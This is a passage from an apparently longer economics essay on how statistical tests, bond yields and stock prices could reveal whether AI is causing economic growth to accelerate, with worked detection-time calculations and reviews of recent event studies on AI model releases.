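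Even if the probability of high growth rose to 99% over the next few years, the economy would have a productivity trend of about 3% a year, much like that of 1947–1972 or the decade after 1996. Neither period led to continuing acceleration. Over the longer run, the boom of the 1990s was a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Ten years of growth at 2.9% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and then growth slowed again.

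Total output might not grow unusually fast either. Hours worked rose by only about 0.4% over the four quarters to mid-2026, so productivity growth of 3% would imply business output growth of around 3.4%. In the late 1990s, output grew faster because hours were rising as well.

If productivity growth rose to 3%, then 5%, then 10%, the estimated probability of high growth in a model with two fixed trends would simply stay close to 100%. The evidence of acceleration would appear in its forecast errors. Suppose productivity growth starts at 3% and then follows the accelerating path in the first section's worked example:

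| Decade | Average growth if accelerating | Forecast from a fixed 3% trend | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.3% | 3.0% | 0.3 points |
| Second | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| Third | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.1 |

With quarterly noise of 3.5 points, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.55 points. The first decade's error would be too small to distinguish from noise, while the third's would be almost four standard errors from zero. A single large error could still mean the economy had moved to a third, higher but steady trend, but a series of growing errors in the same direction would be harder to explain that way.

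A model that lets trend growth drift could follow such a path, although its estimates would lag. With a k of 10% a year, the estimated trend would be more than a percentage point too low if growth rose by 0.14 points a year, the average pace in the example's third decade. Economists could compare this model's forecasts with those of a model that allows only a few fixed trends. The evidence for acceleration would be more convincing if the drifting model kept forecasting better, growth rose above its postwar range, and adjusted TFP accelerated too. Growth would also have to keep rising after investment leveled off as a share of GDP, since an investment boom could otherwise account for part of the increase.

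## Explosive-root tests and the time needed to detect acceleration

Explosive-root tests check whether a series grows faster as it gets larger. They come closer to capturing a growth rate that keeps rising than a model with a few fixed trends, which cannot represent one. Financial economists developed these tests to find bubbles in share and house prices. Economists could adapt them to GDP, and the same mathematics shows roughly how many years of data a test for acceleration needs.

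### How the bubble test works

In the standard theory of asset prices, a share is worth its expected dividends, discounted to the present. Investors may pay more than that if they expect to sell at an even higher price. The excess, called a bubble, must grow on average at the rate of return that investors require. If they require 5%, a $10 bubble has to reach $10.50 after one year and about $11.03 after two, an explosive root of 1.05. Dividends do not normally have such a root, so explosive prices suggest a bubble.

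In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013) look for this pattern with the following regression:

Δy_t = α + β·y_(t−1) + lagged changes in y + random shock

Here y is the series under study, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends, and β equals ρ − 1, so a positive β means an explosive root. The Zivot–Andrews test uses a similar regression but checks whether the coefficient is negative.

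A single regression on the whole series often misses bubbles because they burst. A price that soars and crashes several times can look as if it keeps returning to an average. Phillips and his coauthors therefore search many shorter periods:

1. Choose a minimum window, such as 36 months.
2. Run the regression on every window at least that long, with every possible start and end.
3. Keep the largest t-statistic on β.
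4. Simulate thousands of series that have a unit root but no bubble, and repeat the whole search on each one. The threshold is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulations.

The fourth step is essential for the same reason it is in the search for a break date. For the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010, the search covers about 1.35 million windows. The table shows how the threshold rises with the number of windows. Its last two rows are for 400 observations and a minimum window of 40.

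| Windows | 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| The whole series only | −0.08 |
| Every window that begins with the first observation | 1.50 |
| Every window | 2.21 |

The first threshold is negative because the regression tends to underestimate β when the series has a unit root.

To date a bubble, the economists fix the end of the window at a particular month and vary only the start. They count the bubble as beginning when the largest statistic first passes its threshold and ending when it falls back below. The calculation for each month uses only data up to that month, so it can serve as an early warning.

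In the S&P 500 data, this method detected the boom and crash of the late 1920s, the postwar boom in 1954, the run-up to the October 1987 crash and the dot-com bubble. It also signaled during the banking panic of 1907, the crash of 1974 and the subprime crisis. Collapses as well as booms can therefore trigger a signal, and on GDP data the test might well respond to the Great Depression.

### Why the test needs changes for GDP

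If GDP grows at a constant 3% a year, each year's GDP is 1.03 times the previous year's. The series in dollars then has a root of 1.03, which is explosive because it is above 1. A test on the level of GDP would therefore find explosive growth even in an economy whose growth rate had never changed.

Taking logs solves this problem. Constant growth then adds the same amount to log GDP every year, apart from random shocks. If those shocks are permanent, log GDP has a unit root and a steady upward drift, which is a suitable null hypothesis.

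However, the threshold depends on the drift. In *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behaviour*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2014) simulated an earlier version of the test, in which every window begins with the first observation. The 5% threshold was 1.54 with negligible drift and 2.92 with strong drift.

The assumption about drift mattered for the Nasdaq stock index from 1973 to 2009, which had a statistic of 2.56. That is significant if the drift is negligible but not if it is strong. Phillips and colleagues rejected the strong-drift version because it implied an unrealistic long-run average return of 100% on the index. A strong drift is much more plausible for US GDP, which has grown by an average of about 3.2% a year since 1948, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Because average growth is larger than a typical yearly shock, the higher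 threshold is appropriate for GDP.

Using the lower threshold would produce many false alarms. *Rational Bubbles* (Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola, 2023) argues that thresholds based on negligible drift lead researchers to find too many bubbles even in asset prices. The problem should be worse for GDP, which has a much steadier upward trend.

A one-time step in growth can also trigger the test. Suppose growth moves from 2% to 4% and stays there. Output and growth are both higher after the step, so the regression estimates that growth rises with the size of the economy. *Fixed and Recursive Right-Tailed Dickey–Fuller Tests in the Presence of a Break* (Sollis, 2016) showed that a break in drift can make both the single test and the version with many windows signal an explosive root when there is none. One possible remedy is to estimate the break date first and allow for it in the test, but a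 gradual acceleration can look like a break.

The standard thresholds for explosive-root tests are based on constant volatility, but the standard deviation of annual US growth fell from about 2.8 percentage points in 1948–1984 to 1.5 in 1985–2019. Regime-switching versions of the test can also misclassify a volatile period as an explosive one.

These difficulties may help explain why economists have rarely, if ever, used the tests to look for accelerating growth. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022), a review of the field, lists applications to shares, housing, cryptocurrencies, commodities, art and Yugoslavia's hyperinflation, but none to output or productivity. The closest is a study of the ratio of US government debt to GDP. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposed applying the tests to the share prices of AI companies, but warned that explosive prices may reflect explosive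 growth in the underlying business.

### How small the signal is

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is g = s·y^B. When output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B percent of its current value. Output grows at the rate g, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate B·g. Its yearly change is therefore

dg/dt = B·g²

If growth is 3% and B is 0.55, the estimate from world history, the growth rate rises by 0.55 × 0.03² = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, a year. The growth rate then has an explosive root of about 1.017, but the yearly rise is tiny compared with random variation of 2.3 percentage points.

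That variation makes the test almost useless when run directly on growth rates. A very good year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so growth seems to return quickly to an average. In the first 30 years of the worked example, growth nearly doubles from 3.0% to 5.9%. Yet with noise of 2.3 percentage points, a regression of each year's growth on the previous year's would typically give a root of only about 0.12. This is another reason Jones's rejection of a unit root in US growth is weak evidence against slow acceleration.

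Log output is a better choice because it accumulates many years of growth, so the noise in any one year matters less. In the regression on log output, β is approximately B·g, or 0.0165 in this example. Log output rises in nearly a straight line, so regressing growth on the previous year's log output is almost the same as regressing it on time. A simple test for a trend in growth therefore shows how much data the regression on log output would need.

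### How long it takes to detect a trend

Suppose an economist fits a straight line to T years of growth rates. If the noise is independent from year to year and has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is approximately

σ·√(12/T³)

The variance of the estimate falls with the cube of the number of years, so doubling the length of the record reduces the standard error by almost two-thirds. A longer record helps because it contains more observations and growth has had more time to change.

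For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimated slope must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true slope, b, must be about 2.49 standard errors above zero. Solving for T gives

T = (12 × (2.49·σ/b)²)^(1/3)

The table uses this formula with σ at 2.3 points and growth starting at 3%.

| Yearly rise in the growth rate | Years needed | Growth rate by then |
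|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 54 | 5.7% |
| 0.1 points | 34 | 6.4% |
| 0.25 points | 18 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 points | 12 | 8.8% |
| 1 point | 7 | 10.3% |

A faster acceleration takes less time to detect, but the economy is growing faster by the time the test detects it. In the last row, growth has more than tripled. Most people would have noticed by then, although the test would still help rule out a run of good luck.

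The detection time depends moderately on the noise estimate. The 2.3 points used here match the variation in annual US GDP growth from 1948 to 2024, and the slowest case then takes 54 years to detect. It would take 41 years with the 1.5 points of the calmer period from 1985 to 2019, and 78 years with the roughly four points implied by Jones's data on output per person since 1880.

#### Hyperbolic growth does not follow a straight line

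The first row assumes that growth rises by 0.05 points every year, whereas in hyperbolic growth each year's increase is larger than the last. In the worked example, growth would reach about 27% by year 54, and the trend test would reach 80% power after about 33 years, when growth would be 6.6%. The first row's 54 years therefore overstates the time needed to detect this kind of acceleration, though 33 years is still long.

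In the last row, growth rises by one percentage point a year, much faster than in the early years of the worked example. For growth to rise that fast from a starting rate of 3%, B would have to be about 11. With a B of 0.55, it rises that fast only once it has reached about 13.5%. An acceleration fast enough to detect within a decade would therefore need much stronger feedback than the historical estimates suggest. This might happen if AI changed how research and production work.

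#### What lengthens or shortens the wait

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Growth rises 0.05 points a year | Worked example | Growth rises 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent annual noise | 54 years | 33 | 7 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between one year's noise and the next | 67 | 37 | 9 |
| Quarterly data with independent noise | 54 | 33 | 7 |
| Earlier average growth and start date known | 34 | 26 | 5 |
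| Threshold of 2.92 instead of 1.645 | 72 | 39 | 10 |

With serial correlation, each new observation adds less information, and a long boom can look like a trend. For US GDP growth since 1948, the correlation between one year and the next is only about 0.1, which would raise the 54 years to about 58. Productivity or output per person could have a different correlation.

Quarterly data provide four times as many observations as annual data, but each annualized quarterly growth figure is about twice as noisy as the annual one, and the two effects cancel out. The main advantage of quarterly data is that the latest figure arrives sooner. Economists who calculate growth over the previous four quarters and update it every quarter have to account for overlap, because consecutive figures share three of their four quarters of data and are far from independent.

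Knowing the earlier average helps much more. An economist who knows that growth used to average 3% doesn't have to estimate where the line starts, which halves the standard error of the slope. If the old average is instead estimated from 75 years of noisy data, the wait in the first column is about 38 years rather than 34. This calculation also assumes the economist knows when the acceleration began. Searching for the date would raise the threshold and reduce the gain.

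An existing decline in growth can also delay detection. From 1948 to 2024, US GDP growth fell by an average of about 0.03 percentage points a year, partly because the population grew more slowly. The standard error is 0.012 points, so there is evidence of a slowdown over the whole period. If that decline continued while a new force raised growth by 0.05 points a year, growth would rise by only about 0.02 points a year. A test that ignored the old trend would then take around 95 years to detect the change. Economists can reduce this delay by allowing for the decline or by studying output per person, but extending the old trend requires assuming that it would otherwise have continued.

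The last row uses the threshold for an explosive-root test with strong drift. Its waiting times are slightly too long because the search allows several chances to detect the acceleration. Even so, the higher threshold makes the search slower than a single trend test.

These waits are much longer than the roughly two years the Cleveland Fed's model took in the 1990s, but that model only had to detect a jump between two fixed trends, not a continuing rise.

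### Testing the strength of the feedback

Another approach is to estimate the feedback itself. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes such a test for AI capability. The test estimates the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. If this feedback elasticity stays above one, capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

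The same idea applies to output. Taking logs of the hyperbolic equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) gives

log(dy/dt) = log(s) + (1 + B)·log(y)

The feedback elasticity is the slope of this line, 1 + B. Steady exponential growth has an elasticity of one. For example, an economy of 100 that grows by 3% a year adds 3 in a year, and after doubling it adds 6. If B were 0.55, the elasticity would be 1.55, and the same economy would add about 8.8 a year after doubling.

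Jafari and colleagues estimate the slope over a rolling window, which moves forward as new data arrive. They adjust the estimate's standard error for serial correlation and conclude that the feedback is strong enough for a singularity if the estimate is significantly above one.

For US output, this test needs about as much data as the trend test. Noise of 2.3 percentage points around 3% growth is about 77% of the growth rate. With that figure and an elasticity of 1.55, the paper's formula for the required sample size again gives 54 years. With a B of 0.15, the value implied by US research data, the test would need about 129 years of data.

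A shorter window would respond faster but be too noisy. With 20 years of data, the standard error of the elasticity would be about 1. The estimate would have to exceed 2.6 to be significant, so the test would detect a true elasticity of 1.55 only about 14% of the time.

This low statistical power matters because Jafari and colleagues also use the test to certify that a singularity is not coming. They require that the test fail to reject an elasticity of one or less for a sustained period, and that physical limits, such as power supply and bandwidth, cap the speed of improvement. But the cap in their theorem is strict enough to rule out a finite-time singularity by itself. If the cap is in doubt, a nonsignificant result from 20 years of US data would add very little, because the test would usually miss the feedback even if it were real.

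They also describe a sustained break in the trend as a necessary sign of a singularity, but their formula only requires the estimated elasticity to stay above a value slightly less than one. An economy with steady exponential growth could meet that requirement, so the requirement would not distinguish continuing acceleration from the ordinary US trend.

A regression that uses the log of the growth rate has to leave out years in which output fell, because negative numbers have no log. Output fell in 10 of the 77 years from 1948 to 2024. Leaving those years out raises average growth in the sample, and it can change the estimated slope if recessions were more common in one part of the period. Regressing the growth rate itself on log output avoids this problem, because the growth rate can then be negative.

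Output has one advantage over AI capability, a natural scale with a meaningful zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability index. On that index, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 points a year, which would be a feedback elasticity of zero. But the paper also converts the index into the length of the tasks that models can complete, and on that scale the same progress is exponential, with an elasticity of one. Even adding a constant to an index changes Jafari and colleagues' elasticity, although they maintain that it does not depend on the choice of scale.

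Ho and colleagues found that their index could detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. New models and test scores appear often, so the index might show an acceleration well before GDP did. An acceleration in AI progress would not establish that the economy was accelerating, because better models may take years to affect output, or bottlenecks elsewhere may limit their effect.

### Repeating the test as new data arrive

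The detection times assume a single test on a date chosen in advance. In practice, people would test every year or every quarter and announce an acceleration at the first significant result. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the Stanford tracker's monthly ratings.

Suppose the underlying growth rate never changes, and an economist tests every year whether average growth since monitoring began differs from the old rate, using the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five years, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. This chance rises more slowly than it would with independent tests because each test reuses the earlier data, but it still approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

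In 1996 the econometricians Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White designed a method for this situation. It adds up the forecast errors of a model that assumes constant growth. If growth has not changed, positive and negative errors largely cancel out, whereas faster growth makes the sum drift upward. The method compares the sum with a boundary that widens over time, so that if growth has not changed, the chance of the sum ever crossing the boundary is about 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

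In one version, the sum must be at least this many standard errors from zero:

√(7.78 + ln(n/m))

Here m is the number of observations before monitoring starts and n is the total so far. The threshold begins at 2.79 and reaches 2.91 when the record doubles. With 75 years of earlier data, it would therefore barely change over the first few decades.

This protection makes detection slower. Raising the trend test's threshold from 1.645 to 2.79 would increase its waiting time from 54 years to 70 for the slowest acceleration, from 33 to 38 for the worked example, and from 7 to 9 for the fastest.

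The real-time method for dating bubbles has the same problem. In the theory developed by Phillips and colleagues, the chance of a false alarm approaches zero only if the threshold keeps rising as the sample grows. They note that researchers often use a fixed 5% level at each date for convenience, which allows false alarms to accumulate. Requiring a bubble to last for a minimum time, as they do, removes some of the shortest false alarms.

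An acceleration that begins 30 years after monitoring starts also takes longer to detect than one that begins immediately, because the sum already contains 30 years of unrelated noise. Using only recent data would reduce that delay, but a short window has little power against a slow acceleration.

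## What interest rates and asset prices can reveal

Tests on output can detect a change in growth only after it begins, and a slow acceleration could take decades to show. If many investors came to expect explosive growth, interest rates should move before output did, perhaps long before, because anyone who buys a 30-year bond needs some view of the next 30 years. A test based on interest rates therefore measures investors' beliefs about growth, which can be wrong.

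The most useful rates come from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is a real interest rate, the return after inflation.

### From expected growth to the real interest rate

An extra dollar is worth less to people who already consume a lot. Economists commonly assume that its value is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.

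Suppose consumption will grow at the rate g over the next year. Lending a dollar costs c^(−γ) today. Next year it returns e^r dollars, each worth (c·e^g)^(−γ), and people discount that value by e^(−ρ) because they are impatient. They are just willing to lend when the cost equals the benefit:

c^(−γ) = e^(−ρ) · e^r · (c·e^g)^(−γ)

Canceling c^(−γ) and taking logs gives

r = ρ + γ·g

If people expect to be much richer later, they want to save less and borrow more now, so the interest rate has to rise until someone is willing to lend. The table shows what happens when expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, with ρ at 1%.

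| γ | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 10% growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 8 points |
| 2 | 5% | 21% | 16 points |

A bond's yield depends on average expected growth over its life. If γ is 1 and investors expect 2% growth for 20 years and then 10%, the ten-year yield stays at 3%, but the 30-year yield rises to 5.7%. Comparing maturities could therefore help distinguish an acceleration from a one-time step in growth. The next table applies the accelerating path in the first section's worked example to consumption, and compares it with a step that has the same effect on the 30-year yield.

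| Real yield | Constant 3% growth | Step to 4.1% growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year | 4.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 30-year | 4.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The step raises both yields equally, while the acceleration mainly raises the longer-term yield. In principle, investors' trades could reveal this difference today, whereas the trend test on output would need about 33 years of data.

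### Explosive growth and extinction have the same effect

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to cause human extinction would also push up real rates, because there is no reason to save for a future in which nobody is alive. In the equation, a yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, so a 1% risk raises the real rate by about one percentage point. High real rates could therefore be a sign that investors expect either explosive growth or extinction.

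Uncertainty about growth weakens the signal from interest rates. Suppose investors see an 80% chance of 2% growth over the next 30 years and a 20% chance of 10% growth. If γ is 1, the 30-year yield would be 3.7%, compared with 4.6% if investors were certain of the average growth rate, 3.6%. The yield is lower because a bond is worth much more to its owner if growth is slow, so the slow-growth case has more influence on the price.

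Even an extreme outcome has a limited effect. If there is a probability p that money will be worthless in T years, because of either extinction or unlimited abundance, a bond that makes a single payment at that time loses a fraction p of its value. Its yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

A 20% chance of a singularity within 30 years adds only 0.74 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Fairly low real rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect a singularity, but they only weakly suggest that investors consider it impossible.

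Uncertainty about ordinary growth can also lower rates, because people save more as a precaution. If γ is 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points. Increasing the standard deviation of next year's growth from zero to ten percentage points would lower the rate by the same amount.

### Do growth expectations move real rates in practice?

Chow and colleagues tested the link with about 30 years of surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation in 89 countries over the following ten years. They measured real rates both from inflation-linked bonds, which fewer countries issue, and by subtracting expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. After adjusting for default risk, they regressed changes in the real rate on changes in expected growth. Under the simple theory, the coefficient is an estimate of γ.

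| Change measured over | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP | Ordinary bonds: consumption | Ordinary bonds: GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All 12 estimates are positive, and 11 are significant at the 5% level. The average is 0.53, so a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4.2 percentage points to the real interest rate.

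But growth expectations explain at most 10% of the variation in any of these regressions, so most changes in real rates have other causes. The sample also contains nothing like a singularity. The economists excluded cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although including them did not change the direction of the results. Applying the estimates to an eight-point increase is therefore a large extrapolation.

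The evidence on how the risk of catastrophe affects interest rates is more indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it does not show how a shared risk of extinction would affect a national interest rate.

### How bond yields respond to new AI models

Interest rates depend on many things, so economists also study how yields move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields around the release of major AI models. The first version covered 15 release dates from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

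One study measured the change in bond yields from 15 trading days before each AI model release to 15 days after it, then repeated the measurement with 30 days on each side. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The decline usually started in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because some outside experts already had access to the model.

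To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. They also divided the releases by how forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus changed afterward. Forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner after 17 releases and later after 13. The p-values in the table are adjusted for testing many maturities.

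| Releases | 15 days on each side | 30 days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| The 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| The 13 that moved forecasts later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields fell most clearly when AI progress seemed faster than expected, whereas the simple equation predicts that they should rise if AI raises expected growth. The evidence is weaker over the longer window and under a stricter test that makes no assumption about how companies time their releases. Many of the windows also overlap, especially in 2025, and the method for separating them assumes that every release has the same effect.

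Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, checked the result with windows of only three days, which leave less room for unrelated news. They used 26 release dates of the same kind, through September 2025, and four estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have faded. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around the releases, although they rose by about one percentage point or more over the whole period. Three of the four declines were significant at the 10% level. The two studies share most of their dates, so the second checks the method more than it adds new data.

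The natural rate accounts for only part of the drop in yields. Christensen and Rudebusch's daily averages imply that the real yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by about 63 basis points in total during the windows. The four estimates of the natural rate for the same period fell by an average of 28 basis points. Most of the rest reflects changes in the extra return investors demand for holding long-term or hard-to-sell bonds. The growth equation leaves out this extra return.

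The type of model may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Björkegren reports that yields rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. Since both kinds of release can be evidence of technical progress, expected growth alone does not easily explain the difference.

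### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect consumption to grow more slowly or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. With a γ of 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, enough to cancel most of the growth in US living standards. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi consider both figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

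Shareholders may receive the gains from AI while the people whose saving determines bond yields expect to lose income. In Caleb Maresca's model of this scenario, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In a related model by Ricardo Caballero, an AI boom enriches wealthy households, who save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down.

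Faster growth could also make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. If investors fully accounted for this, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insurance against a US government default, which one might expect to fall if safer debt were the main explanation.

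These theories make the test much harder to interpret. A rise in yields could mean that investors expect explosive growth, but under Maresca's assumptions a fall could mean the same thing. The event studies suggest that investors treat AI as important for the whole economy, but they cannot show whether those investors expect it to speed up growth.

### Why real yields are high now

In early 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that low real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. *AGI and the EMH*, another version of their argument, reports that the 10-year and 30-year real yields both ended 2022 at 1.6%.

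Both are much higher today. On November 23, 2026, TIPS yielded 2.78% at ten years and 3.19% at 30 years, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. By December 2 the ten-year yield was 2.91%, EconoTimes reports. A November auction of ten-year TIPS produced the highest real yield since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated the ten-year real rate as mild evidence of transformation.

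If γ is 1, the 1.6-point rise in the 30-year yield would mean that investors expect growth to be 1.6 points higher for three decades. If the rise instead reflects a fear or hope that money will become worthless, and investors saw no chance of that in 2022, they must now put the probability at 38% or more within 30 years. Either belief is possible, but the pattern across maturities does not look much like the accelerating path in the table. The ten-year yield rose by about 1.2 points between the end of 2022 and late November, three-quarters as much as the 30-year yield. On the accelerating path, it rises only about a quarter as much.

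The rise in yields may also have more ordinary explanations. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year Treasury yields between late February and September came from real rates, so expected inflation explains little of it directly. But inflation may have contributed indirectly, since it was 3.8% in the year to October and investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep raising interest rates to reduce it. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) argues that this kind of policy can move long-term real rates for years without any change in the natural rate, because people expect current conditions to last.

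Economists disagree about how much government debt has contributed to higher interest rates. Haver Analytics attributes most of the rise in natural rates across several economies to the growing supply of government debt, while Christensen and Rudebusch found that news about US deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the US increase through September 2025. In *Dollar Downgrade*, Rogoff suggests that investors have become less willing to hold long-term US debt.

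AI could be raising yields simply because companies are borrowing so much to build data centers. When the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield passed 5.61% in September, The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) cited heavy corporate borrowing as well as inflation. A Reuters columnist argues that expected productivity gains are also lifting the natural rate. But heavy borrowing would raise interest rates even if the data centers never made the economy grow faster. To separate the two explanations, economists would need to know what investors expect to happen after the construction boom ends.

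### Investors can be wrong, or see no point in betting

Ten-year real yields reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, well above today's level. If investors were expecting a lasting surge in growth, they were wrong, because the productivity boom ended within about five years. Yields may instead have risen for other reasons, which would show that high rates do not always reflect expectations of faster growth.

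Market prices could also fail to reflect a real acceleration. An investor who expects explosive growth can borrow at today's rates or bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. But the largest profits might come when everyone is already rich and extra money is worth little. Someone who expects extinction would not expect to be alive to spend the profits.

The bet is more attractive if other investors are likely to change their minds sooner. If the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years jumped from 3.2% to 5%, its price would fall by about 42%, and anyone who had bet against it would profit immediately. An investor who expects opinion to change only after growth has accelerated might have to wait decades and could lose money in the meantime.

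The equation itself may also fail during a singularity, because growth raises interest rates only if it makes extra money less valuable. If new technology kept creating products that people badly wanted, such as treatments for aging, people might still want to save for the future even as they became much richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception and note that rates also might not respond to growth if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's.

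### Why stock prices are harder to read

Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. In a simple model, dividends grow at the same rate as consumption and investors require an extra return π for the risk of owning shares. The ratio of share prices to dividends is then

1 / (r + π − g) = 1 / (ρ + π + (γ − 1)·g)

If γ is 1, the two effects cancel out and the ratio does not change with growth. If γ is 2 and ρ and π add up to 4%, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% lowers the ratio from about 17 to 7. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the ratio. Economists disagree about the value of γ, so even a large move in share prices would not show whether growth expectations had risen or fallen.

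Share prices also depend on who receives the profits. A privately held company might build the most valuable AI, or a government might seize it. Expected extinction and expected abundance both push real interest rates up, but extinction would make shares worthless. Shares of AI companies could also rise just because investors expect those companies to take business from others, with little effect on total output.

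Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting, systematic change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the 30 releases. Investors may have already expected most of the news that mattered for profits. Higher profits and higher discount rates could also have offset each other, but the fall in bond yields makes that unlikely.
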